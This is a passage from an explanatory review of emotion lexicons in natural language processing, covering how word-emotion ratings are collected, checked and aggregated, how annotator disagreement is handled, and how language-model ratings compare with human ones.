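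However, avoiding the word does not remove the theory from a dataset. Annotators who must choose one of six emotions are still using a fixed list with a single answer. The list is not neutral either, since the usual six categories come from modern US English. Barrett and colleagues mention categories from other cultures, such as *gigil*, an irresistible urge to squeeze something cute, and *liget*, an exuberant collective aggression.

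The advice also has an ethical purpose. Mohammad warns that carelessly endorsing a theory can spread harmful ideas, such as the belief that outward appearance reveals a person's internal state. He calls this belief physiognomy, a word that traditionally means judging people's character from their faces. In his argument, the word "basic" can imply support for Ekman's theory, which can encourage the belief that faces reveal emotions, and that belief can lead to physiognomy and harm.

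Specialists probably connect "basic emotions" with Ekman, but other readers may take the phrase to mean only common or simple emotions. Mohammad offers no evidence about how people understand it.

The claim that the theory encourages people to read emotions from faces has better support. Barrett and colleagues show that published tables often pair each emotion with a single facial expression, and they quote AI researchers who repeat this simplified version of the theory, although its supporters may deny that every emotion matches one set of movements. The FBI and the US Transportation Security Administration have trained agents to detect emotions and intentions from such expressions in an effort to stop terrorists.

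The comparison with physiognomy is the weakest part of the argument. Facial expressions are movements that may reflect a passing state, while physiognomists drew conclusions about lasting character from permanent features. Someone who infers pain from a friend's wince is also judging an internal state from outward appearance, and that is not pseudo-scientific. But people do confuse features with expressions. Barrett and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to distrust a face whose structure resembles a scowl, and defendants who looked untrustworthy received harsher sentences. An emotion recognition system could make the same mistake with a person whose brow is naturally low.

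The advice is sound because researchers who have not adopted a theory should not imply that they have, although none of this evidence shows that the word "basic" in computing papers has caused harm. Barrett and colleagues recommend similar care when describing faces, such as writing "smile" instead of "expression of happiness". The EU's AI Act also draws this distinction.

### Whether language reveals more than faces

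In the ethics sheet, Mohammad writes that there is "little credible evidence" of a connection between facial expressions and internal emotional states, but substantial work on the idea that language is a window into the mind. His statement about faces is too strong, because an earlier version of the meta-analysis found that the expected facial movements appeared more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear.

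His case for language is mostly indirect. He cites research on emotional language and writers such as Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker on language and the mind, but no experiment that compares words with faces. Combining results from separate studies would be misleading because they can measure different things. In one dataset described earlier, readers identified the emotion behind a short event description about three-quarters of the time, whereas the expected facial expression appeared in 22% of emotional events. The first figure measures how well people interpret a text, and the second measures how often an expression occurs. A fair test would record the same people's words and faces at the same moments and use both to predict how they felt.

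Even that test would probably favour language, because self-report is the usual standard for what someone felt. Someone who writes "I was relieved" and then selects "relief" on a questionnaire has given almost the same answer twice.

Language has a clear advantage over facial expressions because people can use it to name a feeling and explain its cause. "I'm relieved that the test was negative" conveys more than a smile could. But people manage both their words and their faces for social reasons, like the customers who wrote "thank you" out of politeness and the judo winners who smiled at an audience. Mohammad's claim is therefore plausible when people choose to describe their feelings, but unproven for language in general. Lexicon methods also lose part of language's advantage, since a program that counts *relieved* as a positive word does not record who was relieved or why.

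### Word associations change

Essentialism about words treats an association as part of the word itself. Mohammad rejected this view in his 2020 paper, writing that associations "do not indicate an inherent unchangeable attribute". Associations can change, but a lexicon entry is a fixed record of how a group of raters perceived a word at a particular time or, in an automatic lexicon, of how people used it in a particular collection of texts.

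To measure how quickly this happens, Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, estimated the valence of English words over 150 years. They inferred each word's valence from how writers used it in historical texts, since they could not survey readers from the 1850s. More than 5% of the words with a positive or negative association switched from one to the other. *Lean*, for example, became more positive as people came to associate it with fitness instead of weakness, while *pathetic* became more negative.

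A word can change considerably without reversing completely. Even so, most words did not reverse in a century and a half, so a lexicon does not become useless after a few years. Individual words may change much faster after a major event. *Mask*, for instance, probably had different associations in 2021 than in 2019.

The age of a lexicon matters most when the texts come from another period. A current lexicon records the associations of present-day raters. If a researcher uses it to trace the emotions in a Victorian novel, the results may describe how the novel's words strike people now, but they are weaker evidence of how its first readers responded.

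Associations also vary between groups at any one time. Hamilton and colleagues built separate lexicons for 250 Reddit communities and found large differences between them. However, Mohammad cites several studies in which most associations were fairly consistent across many pairs of languages. A general lexicon is therefore useful, but its associations may change over time, and a particular group may not share them.

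Users therefore need to know who gave the ratings and when, because the ratings may be older than the lexicon's release date. The 2025 version of the NRC VAD Lexicon, for example, still includes the ratings published in 2018.

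## Collecting ratings of words from people

A lexicon's scores also depend on which words its makers chose, what they asked people about those words and how they turned the answers into numbers. *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2013) describes these steps for the NRC Emotion Lexicon, including the full questionnaire and the rules for discarding answers. The project does not follow all of the advice for lexicon makers that Mohammad published ten years later.

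### Purpose and word list

Mohammad advises lexicon makers to write down their purpose first, because later choices depend on it. For example, someone studying prejudice in language needs to keep the associations that reflect it, while someone building a program that writes text needs to address them before using the lexicon. Mohammad and Turney wanted to help software detect emotions and to provide a standard for testing automatically built lexicons. They chose Plutchik's eight emotions partly because using hundreds would have cost too much and made the task too hard, and because Ekman's six are mostly negative.

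Mohammad and Turney's list had 10,170 entries, each a word or two-word phrase in one sense. The senses came from a thesaurus, whose thousand or so categories served as rough meanings. Some entries were very frequent nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but about 80% came from the General Inquirer, a 1966 dictionary that marked words as positive or negative. This overlap let the researchers compare new answers with the old labels, but it also meant that an older project had chosen most of their words.

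### The questionnaire

Mohammad and Turney asked five people to answer 12 multiple-choice questions about each entry. The form for *startle* began by asking whether *automobile*, *shake*, *honesty* or *entertain* was closest to it in meaning. The correct answer, *shake*, showed annotators which sense to rate without a long definition. People who did not know the word or clicked at random had a 75% chance of getting this question wrong, and when someone did, Mohammad and Turney discarded that person's other answers about the word.

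The word-level version of the lexicon is less precise. Mohammad explains that he produced one entry per word by combining its senses and keeping every emotion that a majority of annotators had linked to any of them. If annotators linked *shout* to anger in the sense of scolding, the entry would also link it to anger in "Give me a shout if you need any help."

The next questions asked how positive and how negative the word was, and how strongly it was associated with each of the eight emotions: not at all, weakly, moderately or strongly. Each emotion question gave examples instead of a definition, such as *happy* and *fun* for joy. This caused a problem for *startle*, because the surprise question gave *startle* as an example of a strong association. The last question asked whether the word was itself an emotion.

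Mohammad's later advice is to include both definitions and examples, though he still considers examples more important. He also recommends brief instructions, an explanation of the purpose and a box for comments, and he wants lexicon makers to publish the questionnaire so that users can interpret the scores. He now prefers a separate task for each emotion or dimension because switching between them takes mental effort, whereas the 2013 form asked about ten in a row. He cites no experiment comparing the two layouts, and separate tasks would mean repeating the word-choice question in each one.

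### Recruiting and treating annotators

Mohammad favours large numbers of ordinary speakers over a few experts, because people are the best judges of how they use words to express emotions. He and Turney recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The final data came from about 2,216 people, but about 300 of them completed roughly 85% of the 38,726 questionnaires. A small group's perceptions can therefore dominate a lexicon even when many people contribute to it. Mohammad advises makers to recruit from under-represented groups and document annotators' backgrounds, but this will help only if they also check how much each group contributed.

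Workers earned four cents for a questionnaire that took about a minute, or $2.40 an hour, about a third of the US federal minimum wage at the time. They received nothing for a form with a missing answer, although Mohammad and Turney paid in full when their own word-choice question was faulty. The NRC's ethics committee had approved the survey, so ethics review did not guarantee good pay. Mohammad now tells makers to work out fair compensation and to state the pay and the time required in advance, but he does not suggest a minimum rate.

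He also asks that, before people consent, makers explain the task, its risks and the information they will collect. Rating words can be distressing if many of them concern abuse or death, or if the task is to rate how frightening they are. In such cases, he wants annotators to have somewhere to get help. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026) add that researchers should tell people if their ratings will train an AI model, and that people should be able to refuse this and still take part.

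### Checking the answers

Mohammad recommends quality control before, during and after the ratings. Annotators can first take a training or qualification test. During the work, lexicon makers can mix in check questions, about 5% of the total, with acceptable answers chosen in advance. Annotators who miss one are told immediately, so the checks also train them. If someone's accuracy falls below a threshold such as 80%, the makers exclude them and discard all their answers.

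This threshold is crude for people who answer few questions. Someone who answers 100 questions will see about five checks, so one mistake lowers their accuracy to 80% and a second gets them excluded. The checks also need fairly clear answers, because makers who use a debatable word may exclude careful people who disagree with them. Accepting several answers to a check question, as Mohammad allows, reduces this risk.

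Mohammad and Turney did most of their checking after collecting the ratings. They discarded incomplete forms and 1,045 entries for which at least three people disagreed with the thesaurus about the meaning. They removed everyone who got more than a third of the word-choice questions wrong, and another 111 people whose rate of agreement with the majority was unusually far from the average. They kept 8,883 entries, each with at least three valid questionnaires. The rule about agreement with the majority is the most questionable, because it can remove sincere people with unusual views along with careless ones. It also tends to raise agreement among those who remain.

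### Agreement and the wording of the question

To measure agreement, Mohammad and Turney reduced the four answers to two, counting "not" and "weakly" as no association. On average across the eight emotions, all five annotators agreed on 61% of the entries, and at least four agreed on 85%.

Much of this agreement was easy to reach, because most words have no link to most emotions. If 85% of answers were "no", two people who answered at random in that proportion would agree about 75% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.29, ranging from 0.39 for anger and sadness to 0.14 for anticipation. Mohammad and Turney note that kappa may be too low when one answer is much more common than the other. Even so, the labels for anticipation are much less reliable than those for anger.

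The online workers' ratings can be checked against the WordNet Affect Lexicon, an older list labelled by hand-picked judges. The workers linked 94% of its sadness words to sadness and 83% of its anger words to anger, but only 66% of its surprise words to surprise. Some mismatches probably come from errors in the older list, which included *gravel* among its anger words.

In a pilot study of about 2,100 entries, Mohammad and Turney compared asking whether a word is "associated" with an emotion and asking whether it "evokes" the emotion. All five annotators agreed 61.0% of the time with "associated" and 55.8% with "evokes". The gap was largest for anticipation (49.6% against 34.8%) and surprise (67.3% against 54.0%). For fear and sadness, agreement was slightly higher with "evokes". Mohammad and Turney used "associated" for the rest of the project. They suspected that "evokes" led people to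 draw on personal experience, while "associated" led them to report what is widely accepted.

They did not test this explanation, but psychologists similarly distinguish feeling pleasure from knowing that something is pleasant. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* gave its participants the example of a picture of an amusement park. Someone may feel little happiness when looking at the picture, yet know that visiting the park is a positive event.

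If the two wordings measure different things, higher agreement does not make one of them better. People would agree almost perfectly on how many letters a word has, but their answers would not measure emotion. "Associated" suits a lexicon of shared perceptions. A study of how words affect readers needs a question that preserves personal differences, because they are part of what the researcher wants to measure. Mohammad (2023) also treats the choice as dependent on the lexicon maker's purpose. Researchers can ask both kinds of question, as in *Taboo language across the globe*, where people rated how offensive they personally found a word and, separately, how unacceptable it is in most social situations.

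Mohammad's later papers describe the more successful wording as asking how speakers of a language perceive a word. The 2013 questionnaire did not mention other speakers, so the pilot does not show that explicitly asking about them would increase agreement.

Lexicons with the same column headings may therefore measure different things. In 2013, Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues published a widely used list of 13,915 English words that includes arousal scores. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) reproduces the list's rating instructions, which told people to rate how they *felt* while reading each word. The arousal scores are therefore closer to measuring the emotion a word evokes than the emotion people associate with it.

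### Rating scales, pairs and best–worst scaling

Four answer options are too few for fine distinctions, so researchers often ask people to place each word on a numbered scale and average the ratings. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) lists several weaknesses of this method. One person may give *good* a 7 and another an 8 although they feel the same about it. The same person may give a different number a week later. Many people prefer a certain part of the scale, such as the middle. Any fixed number of points can also be too few for some people and too many for others.

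Paired comparisons avoid these problems by having people choose which of two words is, for example, more positive. However, N words form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 words would need 499,500 comparisons.

Best–worst scaling requires far fewer judgements than comparing every pair of words. Annotators usually see four words and choose the highest and the lowest on the quality being rated. Suppose someone sees *banquet*, *lullaby*, *ceramic* and *funeral*, and chooses *banquet* as the most positive and *funeral* as the least. *Banquet* then ranks above the other three, and *lullaby* and *ceramic* rank above *funeral*. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except *lullaby* and *ceramic*.

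*You are an expert annotator* (2024) gives the usual formula for a word's score:

**score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ number of judgements that included the word**

The score lies between −1 and 1. Mohammad recommends twice as many sets as words, with three judgements of each set. A list of 1,000 words would need 2,000 sets of four and 6,000 judgements. Each judgement covers four words, so each word would appear in 24 judgements on average. A word that appeared 24 times, and that annotators chose as best 15 times and as worst once, would score (15 − 1) ÷ 24, or 0.58.

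A word would score 0 if annotators never chose it as best or worst, but also if they chose it as best eight times and as worst eight times. Users can tell a neutral word from a divisive one only if the lexicon's makers release the individual answers.

### How reliable the methods are

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared rating scales with best–worst scaling on 3,207 English terms. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases that included words such as *not*, *might* or *very*. Each method used about 64,000 judgements from native English speakers in the United States. On the rating scale, 20 people scored each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, 10 people judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms.

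The main measure was split-half reliability. Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly divided each method's answers into two halves, computed scores from each half, and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

| Terms | Best–worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negating word | 0.91 | 0.78 |
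| Positive phrases with a negating word, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best–worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with about 30% of the judgements that the rating scale needed. When people used a rating scale to rate the same term twice, minutes to days apart, they changed their rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

The advantage is therefore greatest for projects with small budgets or difficult phrases, and slight for single words with many ratings. The two methods also require different amounts of effort per judgement, because a best–worst judgement involves reading four words and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure this effort. They also used a conventional rating scale. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* describes newer scales, for which researchers use experiments to decide where each verbal label belongs, and these might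 have done better.

A reliable method gives similar results when repeated, but it can also repeat its errors. Kiritchenko and Mohammad acknowledge that nobody knows the "true" positivity of a word. *Specificity ratings for Italian data* reports that the psychologists Westbury and Hollis found that word ratings from best–worst scaling had higher predictive validity than ratings from other methods, meaning they better predicted other measurements. The ratings also differed in kind, for reasons that remain unclear. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* applies the method outside emotion research.

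Mohammad used best–worst scaling for the 2018 NRC VAD Lexicon, and *Ousiometrics* notes that its split-half reliability is higher than that of studies that used rating scales. The current version combines these scores with seven-point ratings of the words he added in 2025.

### Why the scores are relative

A best–worst score depends on the other words in the list. If the list contained only *ceramic* and very pleasant words, annotators would choose *ceramic* as the least positive almost every time. Its score would be close to −1, although few people find ceramics unpleasant. Mohammad therefore warns that the midpoint of such a lexicon does not necessarily separate positive from negative words. A score of 0.58 means that the word ranks above words with lower scores, not that it is 58% positive or twice as positive as a word with a score of 0.29.

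Rating scales often have a labelled midpoint, such as "not at all positive or negative", so the sign of an average has some meaning. The size of the average is still hard to interpret because people use the scale differently.

Many users still need a cut-off. For scores from 0 to 1, Mohammad suggests treating words below 0.33 as low and above 0.67 as high, but he considers other thresholds equally suitable and recommends choosing one by looking at the entries. Cut-offs are practical conventions, and the same score may represent different strengths of association in different lexicons.

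### Language models as raters

Language models can estimate scores for 100,000 words within a few hours at very low cost, according to Conde and colleagues. Researchers usually test these estimates by correlating them with average human ratings.

Language models' ratings of valence often match people's closely. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, by Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of the words in ANEW correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for valence, 0.79 for arousal, and between 0.89 and 0.93 for five emotion categories, such as fear and disgust. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025), in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, tested four models on 390 words and 11 properties. About half the correlations for the more advanced models were above 0.9, and the weakest were for arousal, dominance and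 humour. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) also reports weaker results for dominance. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, found strong correlations for valence and arousal in German.

Other results are less favourable. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, asked four models to rate 695 words that children learn early. Valence was among the more dependable properties, but the correlations with people's ratings of arousal were all below 0.45. Kriegmair and Wulff collected 74.9 million ratings from ten models that anyone can download. Across 14 properties, including smell and taste as well as valence and arousal, each model's average correlation with people's ratings was between 0.48 and 0.67. Differences between models in how they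 rated particular words accounted for 4.8% of the variation in valence scores but 22.6% for arousal, so the choice of model matters much more for arousal.

The human ratings may be partly responsible for the trouble with arousal. Kello and colleagues found that models matched people less well on properties where people disagreed more, and they point out that the instructions for arousal did not mention its sexual meaning. The models in these studies, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better.

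Models can closely match people's average ratings while giving less varied answers. Ogg and colleagues ran each model 20 times as if each run were a different participant, and the answers varied less than people's did. Kello and colleagues tested whether models' answers varied most for the words on which people disagreed most, and found correlations from about 0 to 0.5. Repeated runs of one model are not a sample of people, so a lexicon's maker has no ages, nationalities or first languages to document.

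Some of the agreement might also come from memory, since the published ratings may have been in the models' training data. Kello and colleagues argue against simple recall because the models answered mostly in whole or half points, even though the published averages had more decimal places and the instructions allowed decimals. This makes exact copying unlikely, but the published ratings could still have influenced the models.

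Even when models rank words much as people do, they may use a different part of the scale. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that models often compressed or stretched it. This has little effect on a ranking, but a cut-off such as 0.67 could select quite different words from model ratings than from human ones.

Conde and colleagues recommend testing any model against human ratings of about 1,000 words, preferably new ratings that the model cannot have seen. They regard a correlation below 0.7 as too low for the model's scores to replace human ratings. They estimate that a person gives about 1,000 ratings an hour and that 10 to 15 raters are enough for reliable averages on most properties, so the test would take about 10 to 15 hours of annotators' time.

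Conde and colleagues also advise asking the model about each word in a separate query, so that earlier words do not affect the answer, and reporting the exact model, instructions and settings. Companies can change or withdraw commercial models, which may make the scores impossible to reproduce. For now, they recommend using models to extend human ratings, not to replace them. A lexicon maker who follows this advice can have some confidence in a model's average scores for similar words, but would still need to ask people to find out how a particular group perceives those words.

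## Many answers and no single correct label

Lexicon makers have to combine several people's ratings into one entry per word. Mohammad asks makers and users to read that entry as a record of how people perceive the word, not as its "right" or "correct" association. He takes a similar view of emotion labels on texts, where some answers are more appropriate than others and several may be appropriate at once.

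For lexicons, the principle follows almost directly from the definition of an association, because no expert can show that someone who links *dog* to fear is mistaken. It also holds when texts are labeled for perceived emotion, since two readers can accurately report different perceptions of the same post. But readers can be wrong about what the writer felt, as most were about the pride behind the funeral message.

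### What a majority vote hides

The usual way to combine answers is to keep the most frequent one. Suppose ten people judge whether the word *uniform* is associated with fear. Seven belong to group A and three to group B, and the groups might come from different regions. One person from group A and all three from group B say yes. The majority label is "no", by six votes to four, and it does not show that everyone in group B said yes.

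| What the maker publishes | Entry for *uniform* | What users can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | No | What most of these ten people said | That anyone disagreed |
| Proportion | 0.4 yes | That opinion was divided | Whether the four were scattered or mostly from one group |
| Label for each group | A: no; B: yes | That the groups differed | The person in group A who said yes |
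| Raw answers, with groups and annotator codes | Ten separate answers | All of the above | Why each person answered that way |

The majority label also depends on whom the maker recruits. If the maker had recruited seven people from each group and the pattern had stayed the same, eight of the 14 would have said yes and the label would have changed.

Small groups have little chance of affecting a majority label. If group B makes up 10% of the annotators and five people chosen at random rate each word, its members would form a majority for fewer than 1% of the words. About 59% of the words would have no rater from group B, so even the raw answers would not include the group's view of them.

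### What to publish

Mohammad recommends publishing the raw answers alongside the combined ones. He also wants makers to state that a lexicon captures the perceptions of the majority group among its annotators, because users may otherwise take those perceptions as standard and everyone else's as incorrect. In the ethics sheet, he also recommends reporting annotators' demographics in aggregate, such as the share from each country.

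These recommendations do not fully solve the problem Mohammad describes. Suppose the maker of the *uniform* entry published ten anonymous answers and a note that 30% of annotators came from group B. Users could not tell that the four yes votes included all of group B unless each answer carried a group label, which would make individuals easier to identify. Reporting demographics only in aggregate, as he advises, protects privacy better but hides the group differences he wants others to study.

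Datasets vary in how much detail they keep about each annotator's answers. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) compares two that keep individual answers. GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", identifies each annotator by the same code throughout, so researchers can check whether one person repeatedly disagrees with the other annotators. BRIGHTER, which covers 28 languages, includes each person's rating of how strong an emotion is but has no such codes.

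### Training and testing on the spread of answers

Perspectivism is the position that developers should treat disagreement as information, and train and test systems on the spread of answers instead of a single label. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating majority votes as "gold" labels when people usually disagree about emotions. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that single labels force models to express false confidence about ambiguous cases.

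The simplest perspectivist method uses soft labels, which give each possible answer the share of annotators who chose it. The soft label for *uniform* is 0.4 for yes and 0.6 for no, while the hard label is 0 for yes and 1 for no. During training, the model adjusts its estimated probability of yes, *q*, to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

**penalty = −[0.4 × log(q) + 0.6 × log(1 − q)]**

This penalty is lowest when *q* is 0.4, so the model learns to reproduce the division of opinion. With the hard label, the penalty keeps falling as *q* approaches 0, which pushes the model towards certainty. Developers can get a similar effect with hard labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) examines a method that draws a new label from the annotators' answers on each pass through the data, so *uniform* would count as a yes in about 40% of passes. On average, both methods optimise the same objective.

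Soft labels do not show who gave which answer. To keep that information, developers can model each annotator separately. They can give a network a separate output for each annotator, train it on text-annotator pairs, or show a language model some of an annotator's earlier answers and have it predict the next one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead models clusters of annotators who tend to agree.

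Testing also requires new measures, such as the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a model predicts 0.1 for yes and 0.9 for no on *uniform*, and the actual shares are 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

The Manhattan distance ignores the order of answers on a rating scale. If every annotator rates a text's sarcasm as 5 out of 6, a model that predicts 4 and a model that predicts 1 both have a Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, so it is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second.

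### Results from a 2025 competition

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on Learning with Disagreements, a competition in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the spread of answers to each item, and another was to predict each annotator's answer. The baseline gave every item the most frequent answer, or spread of answers, in the training data.

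| What people judged | Annotators | Error on individual answers: best system (baseline) | Distance from the spread: best system (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in online replies, nine languages | 506 | 0.289 (0.316) | 0.422 (0.518) |
| Sarcasm, on a six-point scale | 872 | 0.156 (0.239) | 0.746 (1.170) |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.080 (0.362) | 0.983 (3.231) |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 4 | 0.124 (0.345) | 0.233 (0.595) |

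Lower numbers are better, but the measures differ between rows, so numbers can be compared only within a row. For irony, the distances mean that the best system misjudged the share of people who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. In predicting individual answers about irony, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline.

Systems did much better when the same four people had rated every item. Those people had also explained their answers in writing, and the leading systems used these explanations. Lexicon makers rarely have such explanations, and they usually have hundreds of annotators who each rate only some of the words. The irony results are therefore probably a better guide to what they can expect.

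The three highest-ranked teams predicted individual answers first and then combined them into a distribution. The overall winner used a large language model, which performed much better when given examples of a person's earlier answers. Age, gender and other demographic details had a negligible effect on it, but another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model. A person's past answers may therefore be more useful than their group membership, but only for people whose answers the developer already has. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well systems predict the views of new people. None of the four datasets contained emotion labels, though irony and sarcasm raise similar problems of interpretation.

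Other research suggests that simple methods may be enough. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive 2025 comparison in which soft labels, or treating each person's answer as a separate training example, outperformed more complex approaches. In experiments with images, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that soft labels mainly improved calibration, meaning that the model's confidence on ambiguous items more closely matched how people's opinions were divided.

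### Mistakes, spam and prejudice

One objection to perspectivism is that some answers should not count. Mohammad raises it himself, noting that annotators make mistakes, some answer maliciously, and some hold racist or sexist views. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier work on soft labels for overlooking the noise mixed in with real differences of opinion.

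Check questions catch some careless annotators, but makers often also look for unusual answers afterwards. Mohammad suggests, among other steps, removing responses more than two standard deviations from other people's and using algorithms that estimate which annotators to trust. Like the agreement rule for the NRC Emotion Lexicon, these methods can exclude sincere annotators, such as members of group B, which conflicts with his warning about majority votes.

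Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common methods for filtering out spammers, including MACE, one of the algorithms that Mohammad cites. MACE assumes that each item has one true answer and estimates how likely each annotator is to give it. They used two datasets in which others had already identified the spammers, 15% of the 123 annotators in one and 19% of the 207 in the other. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators, and on one dataset they were never more accurate than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine annotators, so a safe setting leaves most of the spammers in the data.

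The filters failed partly because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most spammers in these datasets were hard to distinguish from genuine annotators, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. This is a particular problem for emotion lexicons, since most words have no link to most emotions. Someone who always clicks "no" when asked about fear will usually agree with the majority, so a filter based on agreement could keep this person and remove a member of group B. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other evidence, such as the time people spend on each answer and their responses to questions with known answers. They had only two suitable datasets, because researchers rarely keep spammers' answers.

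Another approach is to look for disagreement between groups of annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each group can have its own true answer. For *uniform*, the model could assign the answer "no" to group A and "yes" to group B, while still giving less weight to unreliable people in both groups. In simulations with two groups, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

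Smaller groups need more answers per item for their views to be recovered. When a group made up 30% of the simulated annotators, NUTMEG recovered its view with 92% accuracy from five answers per item. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15. With real annotators, the method improved predictions of how polite people found a text but made no significant difference to predictions of how offensive they found it.

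The simulations were a favourable test because Ivey and colleagues generated the data using the model's own assumption that everyone in a group who answers carefully gives the same answer. NUTMEG would therefore treat the yes from the person in group A as noise. It protects minorities that the researcher identified in advance, but it handles disagreement within each group much as a majority vote does.

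Asking annotators to explain their labels gives more direct evidence. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people judged whether one statement followed from another, for 500 pairs, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people reviewed all the anonymized reasons, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. By this standard, 129 of 878 labels were errors. After these were removed, an average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, so much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes.

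This method is slow, taking each person about 41 hours for 500 items. Annotators might also abandon a reasonable view after reading everyone else's reasons. The method may suit emotion less well than logic, because people can find it hard to explain why a word seems frightening. GPT-4, the best automatic method in the study, ranked likely errors less accurately than a simple count of the other annotators' approvals, although current models may do better.

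Prejudice is harder to filter out because it can be sincere, consistent and widely shared. Mohammad gives the example of a majority group that sees a minority as less competent. A majority vote would preserve that view, and a filter for unusual answers might remove the answers of people who reject it. Deciding which associations are prejudiced is a moral judgement, and whether to keep them depends on the lexicon's purpose. Mohammad sensibly recommends separate manual checks and warnings to users, though the checkers bring their own views.

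### What an accuracy score can still mean

Without a correct label, an accuracy score measures how often a system matches the answers the testers chose as the standard. If they use majority labels, a system that outputs "no" for *uniform* is scored as correct, although everyone in group B disagrees. If they compare it with one annotator chosen at random, the same system is scored as wrong 40% of the time, and no other fixed answer would do better. Some of a system's measured error may therefore come from human disagreement that improving the system could not remove.

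Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to measure this share for GoEmotions. With the labels merged into seven classes, a widely used model disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 39% of the time. Inoshita concludes that at least a third of this error is unavoidable for any system that predicts the same annotators' labels from the same text. Estimates of the exact share range from 38% to 103% depending on the statistical method, largely because each comment had only about three annotators. A figure above 100% is a sign that the method overestimates the share. A developer could therefore use the same data to argue either that a system has plenty of room to improve or that it has already reached the limit.

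Even when no single label is right, a prediction can be wrong about the share of a given population that associates *uniform* with fear. Researchers can estimate that share, but ten people give only a rough estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. A system's score for matching a soft label from so few people therefore depends partly on who happened to be recruited.

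Accuracy is also easier to interpret where people mostly agree. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists alternatives to a single score, including studies that report results separately for items with high and low agreement. This can show whether a system fails on clear cases or only on disputed ones. But developers should not simply drop the disputed items from a test, because they include the words that group B perceives differently.

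A system that predicts the spread of answers perfectly may still lead to poor decisions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that comparing distributions tests calibration, not the quality of decisions. For example, a children's reading app might warn parents about a word if even 30% of readers find it frightening, while a study of general trends in fear might count only words that most people associate with it. The app would then flag *uniform*, while the study would leave it out. Both choices could be reasonable. To judge either choice, a tester needs to know whose perceptions matter and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

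## Gaps in coverage: words, meanings, domains and languages

A lexicon can score only the words it contains, and even the largest lexicons leave out part of any language. Coverage is the share of the words, meanings, topics and languages in use that a lexicon or system can handle. Gaps do limited harm if they affect all the texts in a study equally, but if one group of texts contains more missing or misread words than another, the gap can be mistaken for a difference in emotion.

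### Missing words and word forms

Most entries are dictionary forms, as Mohammad notes, so a list with *celebrate* may lack *celebrating*. A program can convert each word of a text to its dictionary form before looking it up, or the lexicon's maker can add the other forms. Loughran and McDonald (2011) took the second approach in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* and expanded a list of 2,005 negative words to 4,187. They chose the forms individually because an automatic rule would have treated *odds* as a form of *odd* and *bitters* as a form of *bitter*.

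Adding forms is harder in languages with many word endings or freely built compounds. Buechel, Rücker and Hahn (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages*, give Finnish, Turkish, Czech and German as examples. They predict the missing scores from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it in a large collection of text. A model learns from words with known scores how these numbers relate to a quality such as valence, then estimates it for other words. It can score the German *Erdbeben* even if *earthquake* is missing from the original English list.

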